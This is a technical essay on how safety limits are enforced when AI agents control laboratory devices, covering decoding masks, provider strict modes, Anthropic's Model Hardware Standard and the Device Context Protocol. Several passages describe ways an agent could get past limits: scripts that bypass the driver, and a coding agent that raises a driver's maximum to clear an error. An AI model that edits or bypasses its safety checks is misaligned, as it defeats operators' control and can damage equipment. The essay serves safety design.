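A grammar works on characters and has no notion of magnitude, so the compiler has to turn "4 to 95" into a pattern of digits. For whole degrees the pattern is:

```
[4-9]  |  [1-8][0-9]  |  9[0-5]
```

That is one digit from 4 to 9, or a number from 10 to 89, or a number from 90 to 95.

Suppose a user asks the heating block for 120 °C, which is above its limit. Without a mask, the model would write 120 in 90% of cases, 95 in 8% and 12 in 2%. (These percentages are invented.) The model writes one digit per token. The first digit is a 1 with probability 92%, and the pattern allows it. The next digit is a 2, which the pattern also allows. The model then gives a probability of about 98% to a 0 and about 2% to ending the number. No valid number starts with 120, so the mask removes the 0, and rescaling raises the probability of ending the number to 100%, which means the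 call is sent with a target of 12 °C.

Over many calls, 92% would have a target of 12 and 8% a target of 95. The most common result is a number the model would almost never have chosen by itself, in a perfectly valid call. The server's range check passes it, and the block holds the samples at 12 °C. Other out-of-range requests go wrong in their own ways under the same pattern:

| Number the model is about to write | What the mask removes | Likely result |
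|---|---|---|
| 120 | the 0 after 12 | 12 |
| 98 | the 8 after 9 | 9, or something from 90 to 95 |
| 3 | the end of the number after 3 | something from 30 to 39 |
| −20 | the minus sign | possibly 20 |

The request for 3 °C is probably the worst of these for a laboratory. The value 3 is below the minimum, but the mask allows the digit because 30 also starts with 3, and then requires a second digit. Samples that should stay just above freezing end up at 30 °C or more.

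With a checker instead of a mask, the model usually writes 120, and the server refuses the call with an error that the model can read. The model can then tell the user that this block doesn't go to 120, or look for another instrument. A simulated home that rejects an impossible request gives an agent the same kind of information. The refusal also leaves a record of the attempt in the log. With the mask, the attempt rate for range violations falls to zero, which looks excellent in a test report, but the mistaken requests behind those attempts still go through as valid calls.

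How much this matters depends on whether too low a setting is dangerous. Setting 12 degrees instead of 120 would probably waste some samples. But if an agent tried to set a cooling pump to 250 millilitres per minute when its maximum was 100, the pump would run at 25.

*AdapTrack* (2025) describes the general problem as constrained output that lands far from the model's intent, where "intent" means only the model's probabilities before masking. A drop in *Z* is a measurable sign of this, and in the example *Z* fell to about 0.02 at the third digit. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) treats each such drop as a penalty that adds up over the output. The penalty for one step is −ln *Z*, which is zero when the mask changes nothing and about 3.8 here. The software running the model could record *Z* and flag a call in which it collapsed halfway through a number, but whoever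 receives the finished call sees only the 12. A low *Z* does not by itself indicate a problem, since *Z* is also tiny at the opening bracket if the model was about to start with a sentence of prose.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Part of the problem is that the mask checks only whether the next token is allowed, not how probable the valid completions after it are. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example, a grammar that accepts only 17 strings of five binary digits, which are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. If the model gives all five-digit binary strings equal probability, each valid one should come up 1 time in 17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros can follow, so 00000 comes up half the time.

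Ideally, blocking invalid output would leave the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs unchanged. Doing this exactly requires knowing, at every step, the total probability of all valid ways to finish, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), the grammar-aligned decoding that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 approaches the ideal gradually, by sampling repeatedly under the grammar and adjusting the token probabilities each time. Other methods converge to the same distribution by keeping a population of partial outputs or by repeatedly editing complete ones, according to *TreeCoder* (2025). All these methods require extra computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, by Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), accepts some distortion in exchange for speed.

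For the heating block, perfect alignment would preserve the 8-to-2 odds between 95 and 12, so 80% of the calls would set a target of 95. (Ordinary masking would give the same result in a model whose vocabulary has 120, 95 and 12 as single tokens, because the mask would remove 120 in one piece.) A target of 95 is a more sensible failure than 12, but the user asked for 120 and still isn't told that the block can't reach it.

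### Which limits the providers enforce

JSON Schema has many keywords, and each provider's strict mode supports only some of them.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes the fullest support for numeric limits as of August 2026: `minimum`, `maximum`, their exclusive versions and `multipleOf`. One of its examples limits a temperature to between −130 and 130, and the heating block's range would work unchanged. OpenAI does not support numeric bounds for fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, so a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own protocols would lose the range limit at this stage. The laboratory would find out, because strict mode returns an error for a schema it cannot handle.

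Anthropic does not enforce numeric ranges during generation. As of October 2026, its *Structured outputs* lists `minimum`, `maximum` and `multipleOf` as unsupported for both structured answers and strict tool calls, so the heating block's definition would produce an error. For structured answers, most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid the error by removing the bound from the schema and adding it to the field's description as text. Some of the helper functions then check the finished answer against the original schema, but one of the TypeScript helpers does not. With that helper, the range is only a format rule in a parameter description and holds only as far as the model follows it.

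A developer can get around this by listing every permitted value. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* does so in its examples, where the number of airline passengers is an `enum` of the integers from 1 to 10. The heating block would need 92 values in whole degrees, or 183 in half degrees. The grammar for the whole-degree list accepts the same digits as the range did, so 120 can again turn into 12.

Google's position is less clear for tools. As of October 2026, Google's *Structured outputs* lists the keywords `minimum` and `maximum` for structured answers. According to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the update that added them built on a schema format that structured answers and function calls already shared. For function calls, an April 2026 version of *Function calling* says that arguments will follow the schema in two modes. These are `ANY`, which forces the model to make a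 call, and `VALIDATED`, a preview feature that also lets it answer in words. It does not say this about the default mode, `AUTO`. Because the keyword list is for structured answers, a developer should test a bound on a function argument before relying on it.

| Provider | Numeric range | How to switch strictness on for tools | Restriction that matters for devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported | `strict: true` | No numeric bounds for fine-tuned models |
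| Anthropic | Not supported, but `enum` can list the values | `strict: true` | At most 20 strict tools per request |
| Google | Supported for structured answers | `ANY` or `VALIDATED` mode | `VALIDATED` is a preview |

These restrictions make strict mode hard to use with the bridges that turn device descriptions into tools. WoT-MCP's generic `invoke_action` tool takes parameters that depend on the device, but OpenAI and Anthropic both require every object in a strict schema to forbid fields that the schema doesn't name, so the parameters can't be left open-ended. The explicit strategy has proper schemas, but twenty heating blocks produce 60 tools, three times Anthropic's limit. A developer could reserve strict mode for the twenty `setTarget` tools, provided that their combined grammar stays within Anthropic's size limits. Anthropic recommends roughly this approach when there are too many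 tools.

None of the three lists of supported keywords includes `if` and `then`, which the JSON Schema version of the lid rule used. OpenAI's strict mode can express the same logic with `anyOf`, which would permit two forms: lid open with a maximum of 40, or lid closed with a maximum of 95. But an exact mask can make a call satisfy this rule by changing the values the model was about to write. OpenAI generates fields in the order in which the schema lists them. If the temperature comes first and the model writes 80, only the closed-lid form can still be valid, so the mask forces the model to write "closed" even if it was about to write "open". If the lid comes first and the model writes "open", a target of 80 becomes 8, since the 8 is valid and the 0 after it is not.

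### How much of JSON Schema the engines cover

A provider's documentation lists what its engine is supposed to enforce. Geng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested what decoding engines do in practice. They collected 9,558 real schemas, including 1,707 definitions of callable functions, and sorted them into ten sets by source and difficulty. They tested six engines on eight of the sets, leaving out the easiest and the hardest: four open ones (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) and OpenAI's and Gemini's.

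The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of coverage. An engine has *declared coverage* of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error. It has *empirical coverage* if its output in the test is also valid. It has *true coverage* if it permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one, which is very hard to establish because there are infinitely many possible outputs. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

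The researchers tested the open engines with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generating one output per schema, with time limits of 40 seconds each for compiling and generating. The best engine covered about twice as many schemas as the worst. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight sets and Llamacpp on the other two. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository, so the benchmark was not independent of Guidance. The closed engines came last on all but one set, but their compliance rates were very high. Geng and colleagues conclude that the providers had implemented only the features they could support reliably. Outlines often ran out of time because ordinary features such as `enum` and limits on array length could take it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

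For a device, an engine that rejects a schema is much less of a problem than one that accepts it and ignores a constraint, so the closed engines' conservative handling of schemas is an advantage. However, the results date from January 2025 and provide little evidence about the providers' current keyword support. Empirical coverage is also a weak test of range limits in particular, because an engine that ignored `maximum` would still pass on the heating block's schema if the model happened to write 60. Anyone who depends on the limit should test it by requesting 120 and checking the output.

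Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. On the function definitions, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model and about 30 for Outlines. Guidance saves time by not running the model when the grammar already determines the next tokens, such as the name of a required field.

### Whether the mask makes answers worse

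When OpenAI launched its strict mode in 2024, it reported that its new model scored 100% on the company's own tests of following complex schemas, while an older model scored under 40%. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* attributes the result to training as well as to the constraint on output. The score measures only whether the output matches the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also scores whether the values are accurate, partly because Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that forcing answers into JSON and similar formats made models reason less well.

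Researchers still disagree about whether the mask causes that loss. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that it mostly doesn't. Let *p*(*y*\*) be the probability of the correct answer *y*\* without a mask, and let *Z*\* be the product of the values of *Z* at each step on the way to that answer. With the mask, the probability becomes

$$p'(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{Z^*} \ge p(y^*),$$

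because no *Z* can exceed 1. If a user wants 60 °C and the model would sometimes write "sixty" instead of the number, masking the word moves its probability to numbers, 60 included. The result assumes that the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same, and that the mask allows the correct answer.

The last assumption fails in the 120 example. The correct response there is not any number from 4 to 95, so the proof does not apply, and the mask replaces an error that software could catch with one that it can't.

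Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names. It reasoned freely, then a second model extracted the answer, with or without a mask. The mask raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside a JSON field, also with a mask, it averaged only 77%, with very large variation, although two of the six models did better that way. This fits the paper's claim that the losses earlier studies attributed to the mask came mainly from the prompt and the output format. Geng and colleagues had also found gains of up to 4% from constraint, even on school arithmetic.

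Some evidence suggests that constraining output can make answers less accurate. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) constrained the format in which a model reviewed its own answers, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Eleven answers changed from wrong to right under the constraint, and the reported statistics are consistent with a sample of 100 in which 23 changed from right to wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) focuses on models below 3 billion parameters, for which keeping to a format may use up much of the model's capacity, and the risk is a wrong answer in a valid schema. Yet *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* found that a 2-billion-parameter model gained more from constraints than a 32-billion-parameter one, as long as the constraint suited the target.

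It seems best to let the model reason freely and constrain only the call. Anthropic's structured outputs already do this by not applying the grammar to the model's thinking. It is unclear how far these percentages apply to device calls, because letter puzzles and arithmetic always have a correct answer that the mask allows.

### What strict mode guarantees for a device

When a model completes a call in strict mode, the arguments match the schema, at least for the keywords the provider enforces. The tool's name is also one that the developer listed. Anthropic guarantees this explicitly, and Google lets developers narrow the choice further with a list of allowed functions. This helps somewhat with the firmware rule, because the model can't generate a call to `update_firmware` if that tool isn't on the list. But if the list includes a tool that runs shell commands, a schema that requires only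 that the command be a string permits any command.

OpenAI and Anthropic warn that the output may not match the schema, even in form, if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the length limit. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of `enum` values, so a mode listed as "Fast cool" may come back as "Fast Cool", and a driver that requires an exact match will reject it.

Strict mode does not guarantee that a value is correct. A target of 50 is valid when the protocol calls for 60, and so is a Fahrenheit number in a Celsius field. Strict mode also does not guarantee that a call comes at the right time, because the mask has no access to the lid sensor and allows the same numbers whether the lid is open or closed. Forcing a call makes this worse, because a model in Google's `ANY` mode can't respond that the lid is open and it should wait unless the developer has given it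 a tool for that. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may make up values. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty parameters or a set sentence in such cases.

The 120 example is also a reason to leave numeric ranges out of strict mode. A developer could use strict mode to enforce field names, types and tool names, state the range in the description, and have a checker enforce it. The checker would then receive the out-of-range 120 and return an error the model can use. The lack of numeric bounds in Anthropic's strict mode is therefore less of a drawback for devices than it seems, provided someone has written the check.

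The server needs that check in any case, because it can't tell from an incoming call whether the client used strict mode. Anthropic advertises "No need to validate and retry tool calls" as a benefit of strict tool use, whereas Google tells developers to always validate the values. For a device that can heat or move something, Google's advice is safer.

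## Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard: limits enforced in the driver

A range check in an MCP server doesn't run if a program on the laboratory computer sends commands directly to the heating block's driver. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) puts the device's description, and apparently the enforcement of its limits, in the driver itself. Anthropic developed MHS with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

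Anthropic did not publish the specification at launch, so most of what outsiders know about MHS comes from Anthropic's announcement and from early partners, as does every result below. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) makes this caveat about the claimed savings in set-up time, and it applies equally to the safety results.

### What an MHS driver contains

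An MHS driver accepts a small set of basic commands. "Read" gets a value from the device, such as the current temperature, and "write" changes one, such as the target temperature. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so agents and devices can find each other without a custom translator for every pair.

The Thing Description separates properties from actions, but in an interface that has only reads and writes, starting a centrifuge is presumably a write to some control value. That would suit range limits well, because software can compare every written value with a bound.

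The driver can also include tags, Anthropic's term for users' descriptions of the device in ordinary language. Tags are meant for facts usually found in a paper manual or known to a technician, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write them directly or let an agent interview them about their equipment. From the tags, the driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and "what safety limits will be enforced".

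Neither MCP nor the Thing Description shows whether a limit is enforced. A program that finds a maximum of 95 in a Thing Description can't tell whether the block would reject 96. An MHS reference file lists some limits as enforced, and also gives facts such as the arm's weight, from which the agent has to work out how fast to swing the arm. If the file clearly separates the two, the agent can tell which limits are enforced and which depend on its own judgement.

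An agent can reach the driver through MCP, the command line, or code files. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*, describes MHS as built on MCP. Shivam, in *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI*, describes MHS as standardising the interface to the hardware, with MCP as one way for an agent to reach it, which is closer to Anthropic's own description. Agents based on other companies' models can also use MHS.

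Manufacturers may end up writing many of the limits. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini that the company is working with device makers on products with MHS already installed. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm. A good description needs limits from both the manufacturer, which knows what the motors can withstand, and the laboratory, which knows that a particular enzyme is ruined at 60 °C. Anthropic hasn't said how a driver would combine these limits, or whether a user could loosen one that the manufacturer set.

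### From a sentence to a refused command

The table follows the heating block's range limit through MHS. The block is still an invented device. The last column shows what Anthropic's announcement contains.

| Step | Heating block | What Anthropic published at launch |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes the limit as a tag | "Keep the block between 4 and 95 °C" | Tags accept natural language, typed by the user or collected by an agent |
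| The driver generates the reference file | The target temperature appears as adjustable, with its range | The kinds of information in the file, but no format |
| Software turns the sentence into a test | `4 <= target <= 95` | Nothing |
| The agent or its script sends a command | Write a target of 120 | The "read" and "write" commands, but no syntax |
| Something refuses the command | The block keeps its old target | A statement that limits will be enforced, but no enforcing component and no error format |

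The third row shows the important gap. A limit written as a sentence can't block a command, so a program has to compare the commanded value with the limit. Anthropic hasn't explained where that program gets the 4 and the 95.

A language model might read the tag once, during set-up, and write the comparison into the driver. An engineer could then inspect and test that code like any other checker. But the model might leave out the lower bound, and the driver would then apply the wrong rule on every check.

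Alternatively, the engineer might enter 4 and 95 in separate numeric fields, and the tag would only explain them. This would be the safest design and the least novel, since `minimum` and `maximum` already work this way.

The driver could also copy the sentence into the reference file without any code behind it. Anthropic's wording excludes this for limits that the file lists as enforced. But users can put anything in a tag, including "go easy on the hinge", which doesn't specify a comparison for the driver to make. It would be useful to know whether the driver reports such a sentence as unenforceable or passes it on to the agent as advice.

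It's also unclear whether the driver rejects the command for 120 with an error or silently reduces the target to 95. A silent reduction would have the same drawback as the mask in strict mode.

Even the location of the check is partly an inference, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the component that enforces the limits. *Model Hardware Standard*, a close reading of the partners' accounts by the IT company noze, places enforcement in the driver, which is the natural interpretation. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a post about Amazon Web Services' robotics library, puts it differently, saying that devices declare their "bounds, interlocks, and emergency stops" and that agents operate within these by default. Amazon is taking part in the preview, so its description deserves some weight, although "by default" leaves open whether someone can switch the limits off.

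The heating block's lid rule is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an operation while some condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open. A driver is a good place for an interlock because it can read the lid sensor just before writing the new target, whereas an input schema has to rely on what the model wrote about the lid. But the word "lid" in the tag would have to be linked to that sensor, and Anthropic has published nothing about how an author does this. The Device Context Protocol, by contrast, includes its limits in a published schema.

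For the firmware rule, the driver must either leave the operation out, as an MCP server can, or know who is asking.

### When the script runs without the agent

Anthropic expects agents to turn much of their work into ordinary code. For long tasks, or operations too fast for a model to reason about step by step, the agent can chain driver commands into a file that runs by itself. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam's position with a camera, and repeated this until it had worked out the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

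QuEra, a quantum computing company, used the same approach to restore a laser to the exact frequency its machines need. Its engineers had spent months on a recovery script that worked 58% of the time. Several instances of Claude rewrote the script in an overnight loop of hundreds of passes. According to noze, the final version succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%, with no agent running. This figure measures recovery from disturbances that QuEra induced. It does not measure how often any version of the script tried to exceed a limit.

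Most of the safeguards covered so far don't apply to a running script. No model is reading the prompt. Strict mode constrains the arguments of tool calls, but the commands a script issues as it runs are not tool calls. If the client asked a person for confirmation, that person approved the script as a whole, perhaps days earlier. If the script calls the driver directly, its commands bypass any MCP server. Only the driver and the device itself can still block a command.

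Suppose an agent writes the following for the heating block, in an invented syntax:

```python
for target in range(60, 130, 10):
    block.write("target_celsius", target)
    wait_minutes(5)
```

The driver accepts 60, 70, 80 and 90 °C and refuses 100, 110 and 120 °C, so the block never overheats, regardless of what the agent intended or when it wrote the file. But a refused command leaves the device in its current state, which isn't always safe. If the script ignores the error, the samples spend 20 minutes at 90 °C instead of five, and the script's log may record temperatures that the block never reached. If the script crashes at the first error, the block stays at 90 °C until somebody notices.

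A single check in the driver covers MCP, the command line and code files, as long as all three go through it. It doesn't cover commands that reach the hardware some other way. At Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, the arm is controlled by a scheduler that watches a folder for job files. Unless the team restricted access to that folder, any program able to save a file there could move the arm without the MHS driver. The plate reader had only on-screen controls and no programming interface. Anthropic says MHS doesn't yet work with such devices, but the researchers wrote a driver for this one. Such a driver can refuse commands sent through it, but it can't stop someone else from using the on-screen controls.

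In the pre-release version of Amazon's library, MHS is one of several networks through which an agent can reach a robot, and a developer chooses among them with a single setting. If the arm's speed limit exists only in the MHS driver, switching to another network could bypass the driver and remove the limit without any change to the agent's code. A limit in the arm's own controller would still apply.

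Some outside developers have built their own checks around MHS. Spires's *Building for the Model Hardware Standard* describes a prototype from Fastly, a company that runs a large network of servers for other businesses. The prototype extends Fastly's existing MCP server and compares every tool call with the target device's declared limits before forwarding it. It also logs each decision and caps the number of commands an agent may send to each device, because repeated commands can wear out hardware even when each is legitimate. Fastly built the prototype without the specification, so it had to guess the format of the declared limits. The check runs at the network's edge, so it can't detect a script running on the laboratory computer.

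Spires also raises the problem of repeated commands, which range limits don't prevent. If the connection drops after the agent sends a command, the agent doesn't know whether the device carried it out and may send it again. Repeating the heating block's target temperature is harmless, but repeating a command to dispense 50 microlitres puts 100 in the well, even though each command is within the limits. An agent would have to check the effect of the first command before repeating it, and such checks are a central concern of Huawei's device contracts.

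### Six blocked faults at Carnegie Mellon

The only published safety test of MHS comes from the Carnegie Mellon pilot. The researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. noze reports that all six were blocked before any device moved.

All six are states of the equipment, not values out of range, so the test concerns rules like the one about the lid, which are the hardest to write into a schema. This makes the result more interesting than a refusal of 120 °C would have been.

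But what did the blocking? Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* credits MHS and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent in the experiments. noze's account specifies neither who issued the commands during the fault test nor which component stopped them. The faults themselves allow several explanations:

- An emergency stop usually halts motion in hardware, whatever the software does.
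- An unreachable device can't receive a command in the first place, so the real question is whether the other devices start without it.
- A driver can find out that the reader is busy by asking for its status.
- Detecting a rotated plate takes a sensor or a camera, and possibly a model that interprets the image.

Claude may have looked at the camera picture, seen the rotated plate and never sent the command. In that case the attempt rate was zero and the test didn't exercise the driver's limits. Alternatively, Claude or a script may have sent the command and the driver refused it. No device moves in either case, so an outside observer can't tell them apart. The difference matters once the agent has written its script and left, because the script won't make the checks the agent would have made unless the agent wrote them into the code.

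The six blocks may instead have happened in the software that coordinates the instruments, which the researchers wrote along with the drivers in about eight hours altogether. A check that stops every device because one of them has a problem seems more natural there than in any single driver. If so, Carnegie Mellon's own code was largely responsible for the blocks, and another laboratory wouldn't get the same protection just by adopting MHS.

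noze calls six faults the right thing to test but a small sample. How small depends again on the mechanism. A driver that refuses to start while the reader reports "busy" will do so every time, and one trial is nearly enough. A model that recognises a rotated plate in one photograph might miss it in the next. The faults were also all present before anything moved, so the test doesn't cover a plate that slips while the arm is carrying it. Nor does it show what an agent would do after a refusal, such as looking for another way to move the arm.

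### Damage within the limits

Genentech's pilot shows how an agent can do harm without breaking any limit. The company used MHS to automate a standard test that measures the amount of protein in a sample, using a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude was asked to find the best pipetting speeds for two liquids, and settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein. Genentech's experts considered both speeds reasonable for the set-up.

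Viscous liquids form bubbles, which distort the volume the pipette draws up and interfere with the sensors. When bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more foam. Anthropic says the researchers had to guide Claude to see that the fault was physical and not a software bug. After they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into reusable instructions for handling liquids.

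Every one of those retries was presumably a valid command. A range limit on pipetting speed wouldn't have helped much either, because the right speed depends on the liquid. A maximum of 140, high enough for water, is fourteen times the speed Claude chose for the protein solution. The device's description covers the pipette but not the liquid. Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, similarly told *Nature* that robots need very specific instructions for pipetting, including the liquid's viscosity and the speed at which to draw it up, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*.

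A cap on repeated commands, like the one in Fastly's prototype, would have limited the foam. For example, the driver could refuse a third attempt in a well after two had failed. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and here they would have learned they needed it from the spoiled well. The cap also wouldn't direct the agent to a clean well.

An encounter with bubbles went better in Tetsuwan's own pilot. A camera spotted them in a tube that the robot arm was holding, and the system searched the laboratory for other connected devices. It then messaged the staff, proposing to move the tube to a centrifuge and spin it gently. The device descriptions helped it find a machine that could solve the problem. Tetsuwan's software uses them in the same way when a protocol specifies 15,000 revolutions per minute without naming a centrifuge. It looks for a compatible machine on the network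 and converts the value into that machine's settings. If one device can't meet a request, the software can therefore send it to another, whereas a simple range check would only refuse it.

At QuEra, by contrast, the agent often stopped to ask for human confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments idle all night. The team said it preferred this to too little caution. The pauses suggest that an agent can't assume everything within the declared limits is safe, and that Claude didn't assume so. In one task, it tuned twelve control parameters that affected one another. Separate range limits can't rule out a bad combination of values that are each within range.

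### SiLA, security and the missing specification

Laboratories already had a standard for connecting instruments, SiLA (Standardisation in Lab Automation), which comes from a consortium of the same name. The second version, SiLA 2, dates from 2018, and developers still maintain it, with software for Python, Java and several other languages. OPC UA does a similar job for industrial equipment in factories. SiLA 2 includes machine-readable definitions of what an instrument can do, so that idea predates MHS.

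The reply, which Mint relays from *Nature*, is that MHS is specifically for connecting instruments to AI agents. According to noze, MHS differs in its description, which is written for a model to read and includes physical constraints and safety limits. This difference is real, but it may not last. The WoT-MCP bridge already presents Thing Descriptions to models, and someone could do the same for SiLA and add prose about details such as the weight of the arm. MHS's advantage would then lie mainly in its drivers. If enough manufacturers ship them, as Universal Robots and Tecan plan to do, a laboratory would get enforced limits without writing any code. Jonah Cool of Anthropic also told Forlini that a shared interface would keep scientists from depending on one vendor's proprietary system, although SiLA could offer the same benefit.

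eSecurity Planet's objection is about access. Anthropic's announcement gives no details of authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation, audit logs or the integrity of drivers. These are separate from the limits on values. A driver that enforces 95 °C perfectly will still accept 90 °C from anyone who can reach it, including an intruder or an agent that has no business with that block.

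Driver integrity deserves more attention than the other items on that list because anyone who can edit the driver can change the limits it holds. An agent that can use the command line and write code files may well be able to edit other files on the same computer. If a script keeps failing because the driver rejects 100 °C, a coding agent asked to fix it could clear the error by raising the driver's maximum to 100. The laboratory could prevent this by running the driver under an account the agent can't modify, or by keeping the critical limits in the device's own controller. Anthropic says it will use the preview to build more safety evaluations and will publish its findings as guidance when it releases MHS as open source. It is also preparing a roadmap for physical safety, aimed partly at misuse.

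For now, outsiders can't check how any of this works. Two days after the launch, noze looked for the specification and found no official code repository, licence, written security model or conformance suite (a set of tests that would show whether a driver follows the standard). Digital Trends reported that Anthropic had announced neither a release date nor a governance model, so it was unclear who would decide on changes. In September 2026, Mint still described free release as a plan. The missing conformance suite may matter most for limits, because without it "MHS-compatible" could describe a driver that refuses 120 °C or one that merely mentions 95 in its reference file.

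In *MHS Will Be Limited in Industrial Applications*, ABI Research doubts that factories will use MHS much for automation, because factories need the same result every time. QuEra's pilot partly addresses this concern. Its recovery script is deterministic code that engineers can read, test and keep under version control, so the agent's unpredictability affected only how the script was developed. This doesn't address the other uses Anthropic advertises, in which an agent supervises equipment live and changes settings as conditions change.

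### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law may affect who can write these limits. On 20 January 2027, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive. TNW reports that it covers AI-based safety functions for the first time, along with machinery whose behaviour evolves by itself. For high-risk categories, manufacturers will no longer be able to self-declare conformity and will need a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products. TNW argues that an MHS file that restricts a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so its author may have written a regulated safety component.

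That conclusion seems premature for the AI provisions. If the driver compares the arm's speed with a fixed number, ordinary software provides the safety, even though an AI agent sends the commands. The driver might still count as a safety component, but it would also count as one if a conventional program operated the arm. If a language model instead read the tag each time and decided whether a command complied with it, the safety function itself would depend on AI. A model that writes the comparison once, for an engineer to review, falls somewhere in between. The legal position may therefore depend on how the tag's sentence is converted into a bound, a step Anthropic has not published.

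TNW's point about authorship is stronger. Regulators are used to safety limits set by a manufacturer's engineers. With MHS, a biologist could set the maximum speed of a robot arm by answering an agent's questions about the laboratory, without realising that the answer had become part of the machine's safety system.

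## The Device Context Protocol: limits written into the protocol's schema

The Device Context Protocol (DCP) is an open-source project for microcontrollers, single-chip computers with little memory that run things like lamps, locks and small laboratory devices. Its developers have published how it stores a limit and refuses a command, which Anthropic has not shown for MHS drivers. The draft specification, version 0.3, dates from May 2026, and the developers have also tested DCP against calls from real language models.

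In DCP, the model sends calls over MCP to the Bridge, a program that runs on an ordinary computer. The Bridge checks each call and passes the ones it accepts to the device as short binary messages. The device's description, called a manifest, lists its commands, called intents.

### The heating block as a manifest

```yaml
dcp: 0.3
device:
  id: heating-block-01
  model: block_v1
  vendor: example.dev

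intents:
  - name: set_target
    params:
      target: { type: float, unit: celsius, range: [4, 95] }
    capability: block.heat
    idempotent: true
    dry_run: true

  - name: read_lid
    returns: { type: string }
    capability: block.read
```

`range` serves the same purpose as `minimum` and `maximum`. `capability` names a permission that the caller must hold, and `dry_run` means that the device can predict a command's result without carrying it out. An implementation conforms to the Device Context Protocol specification only if it enforces declared ranges and capabilities at the Bridge, at the device, or at both.

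That rule covers only what the author declares, and an intent's only required field is its name. Device Context Protocol's *DCP* (2026), the project's package page, says every number declares a unit, but the specification requires one only for durations. Even when a unit is declared, the message to the device contains only the number, so a Fahrenheit value would still go through where Celsius is expected, as long as it fell within the range. A Bridge can help by showing the model the unit, but it isn't required to.

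The manifest has no field for the lid rule, so the block's firmware would have to read the lid sensor and return `denied`. For the firmware rule, the developer can leave the operation out, and DCP goes further than MCP here. The device's commands are in a fixed table compiled into its firmware, so it returns `unknown_intent` for anything else, even if someone writes the message by hand. But in the DCP project's examples, developers install new firmware through the same USB port that carries commands. An agent with a command line on the connected computer could do the same.

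### One command at 60 °C and at 120 °C

Suppose the user asks for 60 °C and the model calls the MCP tool `set_target` with a target of 60. The Bridge checks that the session holds `block.heat`, that the value is a number, and that it lies between 4 and 95. It then builds this message, shown in hexadecimal:

| Bytes | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `01` | Version | 1 |
| `01` | Kind | A call |
| `00 07` | Sequence number | 7, which the reply will repeat |
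| `54 1B` | Intent | A checksum of the name `set_target` |
| `A1 66 74 61 72 67 65 74 FB 40 4E 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Payload | `target: 60.0` in CBOR, a compact binary counterpart of JSON |

The message takes 23 bytes, plus a few more to mark its boundaries on a serial cable. The device looks up `54 1B` in its table, sets the target and replies with a message of kind `02`. The Bridge turns that reply into an MCP result for the model.

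If the model writes 120, the permission and type checks pass but the range check fails. The Bridge rejects the call with the status `range` and sends nothing to the device. The block keeps its old target, and the model can tell the user that the call was refused. It couldn't do this if a decoding mask had turned 120 into 12.

The firmware can return the same status if it has its own range check, but the specification treats the Bridge as the only trust boundary and lets devices rely on it. A script that opens the serial port directly could therefore send the same message with a value of 120, and a block without its own check would heat. To prevent this, the Bridge and the device can share a secret and use it to add a 16-byte signature to every message. The script would then need the secret, which is stored on the computer that runs the Bridge, and the script may well be running on that computer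 too.

### Dry runs and short-lived permissions

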